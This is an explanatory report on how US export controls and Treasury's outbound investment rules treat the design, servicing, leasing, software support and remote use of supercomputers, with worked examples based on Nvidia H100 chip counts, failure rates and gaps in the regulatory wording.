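# Controls on servicing, leasing, software support and remote use of supercomputers

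## What supercomputer controls regulate, and what they were written around

A supercomputer uses thousands of processors, all in one place, to work on one problem at the same time. Governments restrict who may have one because a machine that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion. The United States does this mainly through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules on exporting civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them.

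Supercomputer controls developed around the shipment of machines and their parts across borders, and their installation. A user barred from buying a machine can still gain computing power by having an older one repaired, obtaining new software for it, leasing a machine, renting time on one over a network, or finding investors to pay for any of this. Controls on these activities are newer and patchier than controls on sales.

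### The parts of a supercomputer

In many recent machines, most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips that perform a great many simple calculations at once. The best known are the graphics processors of the US company Nvidia. A server is a box that holds a few of these chips, often eight, together with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. Servers sit in racks joined by a fast network, which lets them work as one machine. The processors constantly swap intermediate results, and a slow link leaves them idle. For that reason, the US definition of a supercomputer excludes computers that work together over the internet across long distances, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) makes clear. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the building needs heavy cooling. Firmware and drivers run each component,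 a scheduler assigns jobs, and mathematical libraries translate a scientist's program into operations the chips can perform.

Any of these parts can fail or go out of date, and the owner needs suppliers long after delivery.

Engineers measure the speed of supercomputers in floating-point operations per second, or flops. A teraflop is a trillion of these, a petaflop a thousand teraflops and an exaflop a thousand petaflops. The fastest machine in the TOP500, a twice-yearly public ranking, is LineShine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. It reached 2.198 exaflops on 13.8 million processor cores, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). But the ranking is a poor measure of the world's computing power. Only 27 of its 500 systems were new in November 2026, the fewest ever. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the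 world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres taking the new hardware.

### Why governments restrict them

Weapons design is the oldest reason for controlling supercomputers. A state that does not test warheads has to calculate how a design change would affect them, and the same kind of calculation is used to design missiles and hypersonic aircraft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives these uses as grounds for restricting China, along with military planning, surveillance of citizens and signals intelligence (intercepting other people's communications). Signals intelligence includes code-breaking, which suits a parallel machine because each processor can try a different set of keys.

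Training AI models is the newer reason for the controls. The 2022 rule already mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security added that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons.

In 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence for American goods. The university had used American processors and boards to build the supercomputers TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which the bureau described as "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The rule gives no evidence for this belief. The Shenzhen centre that now runs LineShine is also on the list, but LineShine still reached the top of the ranking.

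### The legal definition, with a worked example

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, the glossary of the EAR, defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 double-precision petaflops, or at least 200 single-precision petaflops, in 41,600 cubic feet or less. Double precision stores each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant decimal digits, while single precision uses 32 bits and gives about seven. Long physical simulations need the extra digits because rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps.

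The preference for double precision is older than the present definition. In 2006 the US government replaced its formula for computer performance. Officials considered counting processors or measuring memory and network bandwidth, but they settled on double-precision arithmetic as the most meaningful measure, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). They were mainly concerned then with vector machines, which had the greatest value for national security and whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers.

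The "maximum theoretical" figure is the sum of the chips' peak rates, whatever the machine achieves in practice. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports a theoretical figure of 2.736 exaflops for LineShine, which is about a quarter more than its measured speed and 27 times the legal threshold.

The volume in the definition corresponds to 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high. That is enough room for 400 racks, each 4 feet by 4 feet, with no aisles between them. Empty floor between racks counts towards the volume, and a machine may extend over adjacent floors.

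Roughly 1,500 of Nvidia's H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022, are enough to make a supercomputer in law. Nvidia's data sheet lists the standard server version at 67 teraflops in both double and single precision. It therefore takes about 1,493 chips to reach 100 double-precision petaflops and about 2,986 to reach 200 single-precision petaflops, and a machine has to meet only one of these thresholds. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, 1,493 chips would fill 47 racks, far below the limit of 400. At up to 700 watts each, they would draw up to about one megawatt.

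The count depends on which performance figure from the data sheet is used. The H100 reaches 67 double-precision teraflops only on its tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. Its general-purpose circuits reach 34, which would double the count to about 2,900 chips. The word "maximum" in the definition favours the higher figure. The single-precision count is less certain. Nvidia advertises single-precision performance of about one petaflop per chip, but that figure is for TF32, a format that takes 32-bit numbers and drops some of their digits before multiplying. If a regulator accepted Nvidia's description, some 200 H100s would be enough. Neither of the definition's two explanatory notes covers such hybrid formats.

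A bigger problem is that AI developers hardly use double precision. Neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic, so developers train and run them largely in 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit formats. Chip designers have followed this demand. Nvidia, for example, removed most of the double-precision capacity from its Blackwell Ultra chips, from the generation after the H100, to make room for low-precision circuits. If a chip offers one double-precision teraflop, reaching 100 petaflops would take 100,000 chips, but at 32 to a rack the legal volume holds only 12,800. A machine built from such chips could never qualify on double precision, however good it was at training AI. It could still qualify on single precision if each chip managed about 16 teraflops. The definition can therefore still cover AI machines, but through a capacity that has little to do with why they matter and that a designer could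 also reduce.

### Total processing performance

For individual chips the United States uses a different yardstick, total processing performance (TPP), which gives credit for low-precision work:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets normally count this as two operations, hence the factor of 2, so in practice one can multiply the advertised rate in teraflops by the number of bits in the number format. The format with the highest product sets the chip's TPP.

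One correction is necessary. Nvidia's advertised low-precision rates assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half the numbers because they are zero. TPP counts the full calculation, so those rates have to be halved first. For the H100 this gives:

| Format | Advertised teraflops | Without sparsity | Bits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision (tensor cores) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
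| Single precision | 67 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Under the October 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual values, according to the licensing instructions reprinted on the trade-regulation site CustomsMobile. The 1,493 H100s needed to meet the legal definition of a supercomputer have a combined TPP of 23.6 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold of the November 2026 US rule on remote access at a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s.

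### How an export control works

Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, including sending software by download. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. One commenter on the 2022 rule argued that sending a computer out for repair changes neither the end use nor the end user, because the repairer intends only to return it. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed, reasoning that a repair shop uses the item for repair, a warehouse for storage and a scrap firm for destruction, so handing it to any of them is a transfer. No transfer takes place if the repairer comes to the owner's site and the owner keeps possession.

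A transaction may need a licence, which is the government's permission, because of what the item is or what the buyer will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology, with the destinations for which each requires a licence. Rules based on the buyer's use are called end-use controls. The one for supercomputers is section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It applies to many fairly ordinary chips, computers and components once the exporter knows they are destined for a supercomputer in certain countries. One company complained that even a standard laptop could need a licence if somebody used it in such a machine. BIS answered that its definition of a supercomputer was clear enough.

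These countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. China is the most important of them here. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications, except for certain users, such as companies headquartered in the United States or a close partner country. The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let exporters supply some items, such as replacement parts, without applying for a licence, but none applies to the supercomputer end use.

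These export controls apply to items that move or change hands. An item must be "subject to the EAR", because it is American, contains enough American content, or comes from a foreign factory that relies on American technology. Investment controls apply to the investor and the money. If an American fund buys shares in a Chinese company that assembles supercomputers entirely from Chinese parts, no American item is transferred and BIS has nothing to license. The Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, can cover that purchase. It bans certain US investments in Chinese technology firms and requires notice of others. In 2023, Treasury had asked the public whether its supercomputer provisions should extend to further activities. A dealer who ships processors to a Chinese computing centre makes no investment, so only the export rules apply. A separate US-person control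 restricts what Americans may do for a foreign activity, even when no American item or money is involved.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The October 2022 rule put advanced chips, and computers that contain them, on the control list for China. It also created the supercomputer definition and the end-use control, and extended American jurisdiction to many foreign-made items intended for Chinese supercomputers or for 28 organisations already on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the new controls on chips and computers, and five from the new end-use section. The rule restricted US persons' support for advanced chipmaking in China, but a commenter soon pointed out that it had no similar restriction for supercomputing. In October 2023 BIS simplified the test for chips and extended their licence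 requirement to more countries. It also extended the supercomputer end-use control beyond China and Macau to all of Country Group D:5. BIS acknowledged a concern that Chinese users could rent computing power abroad, but put off a response. It has amended the controls several times since, most directly for chip exporters in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

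### The activities in a machine's life

A rule could regulate any of ten activities over the life of a supercomputer. The table compares the wording of section 744.23 with a simpler rule that covers only sale and installation.

| Activity | What it involves | In section 744.23? | In a sale-and-installation rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing chips, network and layout | Yes, as "development" | No |
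| Building | Assembling servers and racks | Yes, as "production" | No |
| Sale | Passing ownership to a customer | Not by itself | Yes |
| Installation | Setting up and connecting on site | Yes | Yes |
| Operation | Running the machine day to day | Yes | No |
| Servicing | Maintenance, repair, overhaul, refurbishing | Yes | No |
| Software support | Updates, drivers, technical advice | Not by name | No |
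| Leasing | Exclusive control without ownership | Not by name | No, unless "sale" includes it |
| Remote use | Running jobs over a network | Not by name | No |
| Disposal | Scrapping, storing or reselling | Not by name | Only a resale |

The entry for sale follows the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has confirmed that merely selling a supercomputer is outside the section, although a seller who knows of a violation can still break the law. A "yes" in the third column means only that the section requires a licence for hardware supplied for the activity, so an engineer who repairs a Chinese machine with Chinese parts does not need a licence under it.

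A rule that covers only sale and installation leaves out the operation, servicing, software support, leasing and remote use of a supercomputer. It also leaves out an organisation that designs and builds a supercomputer for itself, because there is no customer. Such a rule also works poorly for machines that are expanded after installation. A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that an owner could install a computer below the threshold and later upgrade it quietly with parts from someone else. For example, 1,400 processors with the H100's speed provide 94 double-precision petaflops, which is below the legal threshold for a supercomputer, but adding 100 more, delivered a year later as spares, would put the machine above it.

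BIS itself has treated servicing as a way to limit the use of equipment after delivery. When a company asked for the usual licence exceptions to service equipment that had reached China lawfully before October 2022, the agency refused. It answered that parts and components were important to keeping such machines running, and that it no longer supported the machines' use in China.

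## Investing in companies that build, run, lease or service supercomputers

Treasury's outbound investment rule bans Americans from investing in a Chinese company that "develops, installs, sells, or produces" a supercomputer. The rule does not list operating, leasing or servicing, so an American fund may be free to buy a stake in a company that maintains a supercomputer but not in the company that built it.

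### From "installation or sale" to four verbs

The rule began with an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on August 9, 2023. The order covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and Treasury put supercomputers under semiconductors because they depend on advanced chips. On the same day, Treasury issued an advance notice, a request for comments before an agency drafts a rule. The notice, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), described a possible ban on investing in companies engaged in "the installation or sale to third-party customers" of a supercomputer. It used the EAR's performance and volume thresholds.

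The phrase "to third-party customers" may apply only to sales or also to installation. If it applies to both, the ban did not cover a Chinese internet company that built a supercomputer and installed it in its own data centre, since it had no customer for the machine.

Treasury asked the public whether any activities besides installation and sale "should be captured". In the same question, it asked whether the definition could omit the volume limit and how to distinguish a supercomputer from a large data centre that holds several separate clusters. These issues are linked because a ban on investing in anyone who operates a supercomputer would reach much of the cloud industry if ordinary data centres could count as supercomputers.

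Treasury received 60 letters on the notice, many of them from business associations. They generally wanted clearer definitions, closer alignment with other US programmes and a narrow scope that would not hurt American competitiveness. The notice covered firms "engaged in activities" involving a listed technology, and it held investors responsible for what they should have known about those activities. Some commenters said investors would struggle to tell when they "should know". Others asked for worked examples, a public list of the Chinese firms covered, or a minimum level of activity for a firm to count.

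The draft rule of July 2024, US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), replaced the loose wording with a defined term, "covered activity", limited to the activities the rule lists. It also gave numbered examples and described the enquiries an investor ought to make. Treasury refused to set a minimum share of a company's business below which the rule would not apply, reasoning that an activity's share of the business need not match its importance for national security. One small contract can therefore bring a whole company under the rule, so the choice of verbs that define the listed activities matters a good deal.

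The final rule, US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, took effect on January 2, 2025. Its supercomputer clause now covers design and manufacture. The clause no longer mentions third-party customers, so it also covers a company that builds a machine for itself.

The rule defines "develop" and "produce" but not "install" or "sell". To "develop" is to engage in any stage before serial production, including design, substantive modification, prototypes, and the design of a system's configuration and layout. To "produce" is to engage in the stages that follow, such as manufacture, assembly, integration and testing.

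Treasury's general reasoning explains the verbs it added better than those it left out. In 2024 it described the bans as tailored restrictions that would keep Americans from investing in the development of especially dangerous technologies. It focused on deals likely to bring "intangible benefits" as well as money, such as managerial help, a better reputation, and access to skilled staff, markets and further finance. An investor who finds a network architect for a company that designs supercomputers plainly speeds up development, whereas the same help to a company that runs a finished machine increases the use of an existing technology. This would explain why "operates" is missing. It explains the omission of leasing less well, because a lessor puts machines into customers' hands much as a seller does, and Treasury also said that it wanted to avoid loopholes.

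### Which transactions count

The rule applies only if both the company and the deal qualify. A company qualifies if it is Chinese and carries out a listed activity. "Chinese" includes firms anywhere in the world in which Chinese owners hold at least 50 percent. A Malaysian firm that installs supercomputers qualifies if a Chinese group owns half of it, but a Malaysian-owned firm doesn't, even if it leases entire data halls to Chinese customers.

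A holding company can qualify through its stakes in other companies. In one of Treasury's examples, a company owns 10 percent of each of two Chinese firms that carry out listed activities. One firm supplies 30 percent of the holding company's net income and the other supplies 21 percent. Because the total of 51 percent exceeds the 50 percent threshold, investing in the holding company counts as investing in a listed activity.

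Qualifying deals include buying shares or rights to shares, and setting up a joint venture or a new business. Loans count if the lender can convert them into shares or gains certain rights over the borrower. Some investments through foreign funds also count. Where the clause on new businesses mentions leasing, it means an American leasing land, property or other assets in China to start a business, not a Chinese company leasing out computers.

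In its 2023 notice, the US Treasury listed transactions that it did not intend to cover unless the parties used them to evade the rules. The list includes intellectual property licences, purchases of material inputs and ordinary bank lending. It does not name consulting, but a consultant who works for a fee acquires no shares and forms no joint venture. An American company could license a network design to a Chinese supercomputer builder for cash without falling under the investment rule, although the EAR might require a licence for the technology. If the company took the builder's shares as payment, it would be making a banned investment.

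Treasury presents the rule as a complement to export controls. This works reasonably well for licensing, because export controls cover technology, but less well for consulting. Managerial help is one of the benefits Treasury wants to keep from these companies, and management consultants sell it. If their advice contains no controlled technology, neither set of rules is likely to apply.

Loans are another gap in the rules. Roughly 1,500 H100s meet the legal definition of a supercomputer, and at an assumed price of $30,000 a chip they would cost about $45 million. A bank could lend a Chinese company that sum on ordinary terms to buy comparable chips without making a covered investment, but a fund that bought shares in the company for the same amount would have to ask what the company does with its machines.

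Purchases of publicly traded shares are exempt if they give the buyer no more than standard minority shareholder rights. A seat on the board removes the exemption. Which supercomputer activities the rule covers therefore makes no difference to an American who buys shares in a listed cloud company such as Alibaba on the stock exchange. It matters mainly for private companies, joint ventures and takeovers.

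Investors apply these rules themselves. Treasury does not review deals in advance or issue licences, though an investor can request an exemption in the national interest. Whether a deal breaks the rules depends on what the investor knew, or had reason to know, at the time. A fund that invests in a repair company does not break them if the company unexpectedly starts building supercomputers a year later.

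### The four verbs applied to six firms

Suppose an American fund wants to buy new shares in an unlisted Chinese company. In each case below, the company works with machines above the legal threshold.

| Company | Ordinary business | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Builds complete supercomputers and sells them | Yes |
| Installer | Sets up other companies' machines at the customer's site | Yes |
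| Repair contractor | Replaces failed boards, cables and power supplies | No |
| Lessor | Owns machines and gives customers exclusive control of them for a fee | Doubtful |
| Cloud operator | Buys machines and rents out time on them | Doubtful |
| Software vendor | Sells programs that schedule jobs and monitor a cluster | No |

It can be unclear whether even a manufacturer produces supercomputers. A server with eight chips of the H100's speed provides 536 double-precision teraflops, about half of one percent of the threshold. If a company ships 187 such servers to a customer who then connects them, it can argue that it produced servers and the customer produced the supercomputer. The argument is much weaker if the company also designed the network and the layout, because that is development.

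The installer does not have to make or own the supercomputer. The only question is how much of the work counts as installation. A firm that connects the racks and brings the system into service clearly installs it, but a plumber who fits the cooling pipes probably does not.

None of the four verbs describes a repair contractor's work of restoring a machine to its earlier condition. But replacing the processors with faster ones may be a "substantive modification", and so count as development, particularly if it lifts a machine over the threshold. Dismantling a supercomputer and setting it up in another city looks like installation. Because the rule has no minimum level of activity, one such job could be enough to bar the fund from investing in the contractor at all.

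Whether a lessor is covered depends largely on who installs the machine. A finance company that pays the manufacturer and collects rent does not install it, and an ordinary lease is not a sale because it does not transfer ownership. If the lessor's own engineers assemble the racks, the lessor "installs" the machine. A lease that transfers ownership for a token payment after five years is harder to classify because it resembles a sale in instalments, and Treasury could well treat it as one.

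A cloud operator that buys a finished system and has the vendor install it performs none of the four listed activities. But large operators often design their own clusters and have their own staff assemble them, which would be both development and installation. Two operators with identical machines and customers can therefore be treated differently because of who assembled the machines, which has little to do with how dangerous the machines are.

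The software vendor sells a program that runs on a supercomputer, not the supercomputer itself. Its position would change if it helped design the configuration of a machine under construction.

The present rule also covers AI developers. It bans some investments in them and requires notice of others, depending on the purpose of the AI system and the computing power used to train it. An investor in a cloud operator that trains its own models has to check the operator against these provisions too.

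### The 2025 Act and its implementation

Congress enacted the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defence authorisation law. The Act codifies parts of the programme, which had been based on the 2023 executive order (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Act also made high-performance computing and supercomputing a separate sector, alongside AI, quantum technology, semiconductors and hypersonic systems, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025).

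Law firms have described this change differently. Pillsbury wrote that the existing rule does not cover high-performance computing. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) refers to existing restrictions on supercomputer investments that the Act may expand. Skadden's account fits the rule better, because the four verbs already applied to machines above the threshold. The new part is the wider term "high-performance computing", which engineers also use for clusters far too small to meet the legal definition of a supercomputer.

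According to Skadden, the Act lists the sector among technologies that require notice to Treasury, whereas the existing supercomputer clause is a ban. The Act does not force Treasury to relax that ban. Treasury's announcement, reprinted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), describes Treasury's power to set the technical limits of both bans and notice requirements in all five sectors, so Treasury could keep the ban for the largest machines and require notice for smaller ones. Covington (2025) likewise reads the Act as leaving Treasury free to resolve conflicts between the Act and the existing rule.

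The announcement also describes the Act as applying to foreign companies "engaged in" notifiable or prohibited technologies, which brings back the vagueness that commenters disliked in 2023. The phrase covers a company that designs supercomputers, and could reasonably cover one that operates or repairs them. The Act's reach will depend largely on how precisely Treasury's regulations define the activities.

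Treasury published its proposed regulations on October 22, 2026. They would replace the present rule and extend the programme, which now covers China, to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) compares the old and new provisions. Americans would have to notify Treasury of investments in companies that work on high-performance computing interconnects, the fast links between servers. The proposal would ban investments involving several optical components for AI data centres. These provisions would cover parts suppliers that may never have built or installed a complete supercomputer.

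The proposed treatment of AI may matter more to cloud operators than anything in the supercomputer sector. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the proposal would ban investment in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence" system. It would drop the current tests of purpose and training compute. Rhodium Group reads the new definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including agent software. On that reading, the ban would cover investment in a cloud operator with its own chatbot, regardless of who installed its machines. It might also cover investment in a vendor of cluster software if the vendor used its own model to predict failures or assign jobs. For an operator that only rents out hardware, the restrictions would still depend on the supercomputer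 clause.

Treasury also proposes a broader test of who counts as Chinese, which would include companies that a Chinese person can direct "by contract, or otherwise", even without owning half of them. This could bring in some data-centre companies outside China. Leasing a company's machines would not normally meet the test, because a lease does not by itself give control of the company's management.

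None of this is in force yet. Treasury is taking comments until December 7, 2026, and the Act requires final regulations by March 13, 2027, 450 days after enactment. Until then the present rule still applies, and the changes will not be retroactive, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

### Whether to add "operates", "leases" or "services"

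The main argument for covering more activities is that a weapons designer needs computing time, whoever owns the machine. Money invested in a supercomputer builder may improve next year's design, but $45 million invested in an operator can buy a machine outright. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes the broader point that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can (quoted in Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*).

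Operators also need experienced engineers to keep thousands of chips busy, and a well-connected investor can help to recruit them. Treasury's account of intangible benefits closely fits such a company. But in 2023 Treasury gave no figures for the value of these benefits, and it asked the public for data on American investment in the sector. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in 21 months, all concerning semiconductors and AI. The programme bans supercomputer deals outright, so investors do not file notifications for them, and the count cannot be used to estimate how much American money would otherwise have gone into such deals.

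The main argument against covering everyone who "operates" a supercomputer is that the rule would reach too far. A bank, a carmaker or a telephone company could own a cluster large enough to count legally as a supercomputer. Because the rule sets no minimum for computing's share of a company's business, the entire company would be off limits to American private investment even if that share was tiny. In 2023 Treasury said that it did not want to restrict whole sectors.

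"Services" would be worse in this respect. A maintenance company may have thousands of customers, only one of which owns a supercomputer, and its technicians may know only which board in that machine has failed. Before buying shares, an American investor would have to find out the combined performance of every large system under contract. The rule protects investors who make a reasonable enquiry and find nothing, but careful investors would still pay for the enquiry, and some would avoid Chinese IT companies altogether.

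Another objection is that investors from other countries could take the Americans' place. Rhodium Group reports that Treasury worries about this in biotechnology, where American drug companies would face restrictions that their European competitors do not. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), opponents of outbound controls also argue that sanctions and export controls can deal with the risks. That argument is weak for money, which export controls do not cover, but stronger for servicing, because repairs often need components that the EAR already cover.

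The case for adding "leases" is the strongest. A lessor plays the same commercial role as a seller, and there are probably far fewer lessors than companies with large clusters. The present wording also leaves a gap that gives a manufacturer reason to set up a leasing affiliate that never handles the machines. Adding "leases" would close that gap without covering every company that owns a big computer. The case for adding "services" is the weakest, because investors would have to search most widely for companies that usually contribute little to computing power.

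"Operates" is harder to judge. The operators with the clearest military links, such as China's National University of Defense Technology, do not sell shares to foreign funds, so the word would mostly affect commercial companies. Many of these develop AI and would come under the proposed AI ban anyway. For the rest, Treasury could require notice instead of a ban, with a threshold well above 1,500 chips. It now receives about five notifications a month and could handle some more. Under the October 2026 proposal, a notifiable deal would be prohibited if the target is on the Entity List, so a notice requirement would still block investment in operators that the US government has already identified as a danger.

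## Maintenance, repair and engineers on site

Treasury's investment ban does not cover companies that repair supercomputers, but US export law does restrict repairs. Export law tightly controls spare parts for a Chinese supercomputer, but restricts installing them only in particular cases. How much that difference matters depends on how quickly a supercomputer deteriorates without outside help.

### What fails, and how often

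A large machine uses up spare accelerators, memory, cables, network switches, power supplies and pumps, and it needs people who can work out which part has failed. Monitoring software tracks temperatures and error counts, and when a server develops a fault, the scheduler stops sending it work. A technician then runs diagnostic tests and reseats the suspect part, replaces it or sends it away for repair. Before the server goes back into service, the technician runs it at full load for a while, because a damaged chip can produce wrong numbers without any error message.

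*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports what interrupted Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100 chips. There were 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, faults in the chips' high-speed memory caused 72, software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35. An H100's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so a lasting memory fault usually means replacing the whole module.

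The chip and memory faults together give a yearly failure rate:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.09

About 9 percent of the chips would therefore fail in a year. The true replacement rate is probably somewhat lower, since some of these faults may have cleared after a restart. Counting only the 148 faulty chips gives 6 percent.

Newer data suggest that memory is the weak point. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, studied an academic machine in Illinois and found that memory errors were about three times as frequent on each H100 as on the older A100, although the H100's other hardware was more reliable. They estimated that a large machine needs about 5 percent extra capacity to cover failures. Their study counts errors, many of which do not destroy a chip, so it does not replace Meta's figure.

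If 9 percent of the remaining chips fail each year and no spares arrive, 75 percent still work after three years and 62 percent after five. A machine with 3,000 H100s, twice the legal threshold for a supercomputer, would take more than seven years to fall below that threshold, and by then it would be obsolete.

This calculation assumes that someone keeps moving working chips out of broken servers. At the same failure rate, the chance that all eight H100s in a server survive a year is 47 percent. Of the 2,048 servers in a machine the size of Meta's, about 960 would still be complete. A server with seven working chips has some uses, but it is poorly suited to jobs designed for eight. Skilled labour is therefore useful even when the supply of parts has stopped, because a technician who combined good chips from broken servers could bring the number of complete servers back up to about 1,860.

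### Spare parts under section 744.23

The Bureau of Industry and Security's supercomputer end-use control, section 744.23 of the EAR, applies to items destined for a supercomputer's "'development,' 'production,' operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul, or refurbishing". Because the list uses "or", any one of these activities is enough to trigger the control. Elsewhere in the EAR, "use" means all six activities from operation to refurbishing together, so a supplier can argue that repair alone is not "use".

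The rule for chip factories is broader than this one, which covers only certain chips, computers and components. A law-firm alert on JD Supra notes that the October 2022 controls on advanced chip factories covered any item subject to the EAR, including goods too ordinary to appear on the control list. A common American industrial pump would therefore need a licence if it were going to help make chips in an advanced Chinese factory, but this rule would not require one if the pump were going to cool a Chinese supercomputer.

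Foreign-made spare parts can also need a licence, because the October 2022 rule brought many foreign products meant for Chinese supercomputers under the EAR. For example, a network chip made in Taiwan may need an American licence if the seller knows it will be used to repair a supercomputer in China.

BIS counts handing an item to a repair shop as a transfer (in-country), so the owner of a supercomputer in Shenzhen may need a licence to send a controlled American board to a repair shop in the same city. Having visiting engineers repair the board on site avoids this transfer.

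The November 2026 rule extends the control of spare parts to data centres outside China. Morrison Foerster describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced computing items that the supplier knows will go into a data centre providing Chinese companies with computing power above the rule's threshold. That would include a replacement accelerator for such a data centre in Malaysia. The requirement covers items, so it does not by itself stop a technician from working there.

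### The exception for replacement parts

The EAR have a general licence exception for servicing, Servicing and Replacement of Parts and Equipment (RPL). It lets a supplier replace defective parts one for one in equipment that reached its owner lawfully, and return equipment after repair. The supplier may not use it to stockpile spares abroad. A part that improves the machine's capability or performance does not count as a replacement.

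No licence exception applies to the supercomputer end use, so suppliers cannot use RPL to send replacement parts to a Chinese owner whose machine is above the threshold. They may be able to use it for a machine below the threshold. For example, a cluster of 1,400 lawfully supplied chips as fast as the H100 could receive like-for-like replacements if it met the other conditions, but a cluster of 1,600 could not. For Chinese-owned data centres in many other countries, certain exceptions can overcome section 744.23's restriction on supplying advanced chips.

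The exception has become more relevant because the United States has begun to allow some sales of advanced chips to China again. The conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) in January require that the end-use controls do not prohibit the transaction. The new chip licences therefore do not permit the supply or repair of supercomputers, but they do increase the number of smaller machines in China that were lawfully obtained.

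### Machines with an unlawful history

General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, store, use, finance, service or otherwise deal in an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. It is one of the few provisions under which repair work alone can break US export law, whatever the repairer's nationality and even if the repairer brings no parts.

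An American indictment unsealed on December 8, 2026 alleges that an executive working for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). If the allegation is true, an engineer who repairs one of the servers knowing this history risks breaking the law.

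General Prohibition 10 may also cover some Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that the production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably violated the EAR, and that using them anywhere in the world could therefore breach the prohibition. On that view, a foreign contractor who services a machine with Ascend chips takes a legal risk, even though a Chinese company designed them.

The prohibition depends on knowledge of a violation. It also does not cover a machine that China imported lawfully before October 2022, because its export involved no violation. The owner's later use of the machine for military research does not by itself make the original export unlawful.

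### The gap between parts and labour

The result for machines in China above the legal threshold is uneven:

| Machine | Controlled American spare parts | Repair work without parts |
|---|---|---|
| Imported lawfully before October 2022 | Licence needed | Generally free |
| Contains smuggled American chips | Licence needed | Prohibited if the repairer knows |
| Built from Chinese parts outside the EAR | Licence needed | Generally free |

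Most engineers bring something with them. Even taking an ordinary American laptop to China to diagnose a supercomputer may require a licence, and firmware or controlled technical documents are subject to other rules. An engineer can avoid these difficulties by using the owner's tools and relying on experience, which the parts rule does not cover.

Section 744.6, which restricts the activities of US persons, may fill this gap for Americans. The version in BIS's *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* (2011) already covered nuclear explosives and missiles. "US persons" include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised in the United States and their foreign branches, and anyone in the country.

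The current text of *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), forbids U.S. persons from supporting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles without a license, with some differences by country. It also restricts support for plants that make chemical-weapon ingredients and for military-intelligence users in China and several other countries. "Support" includes any service or employment that the person knows may help any of these, and servicing is one of the examples listed.

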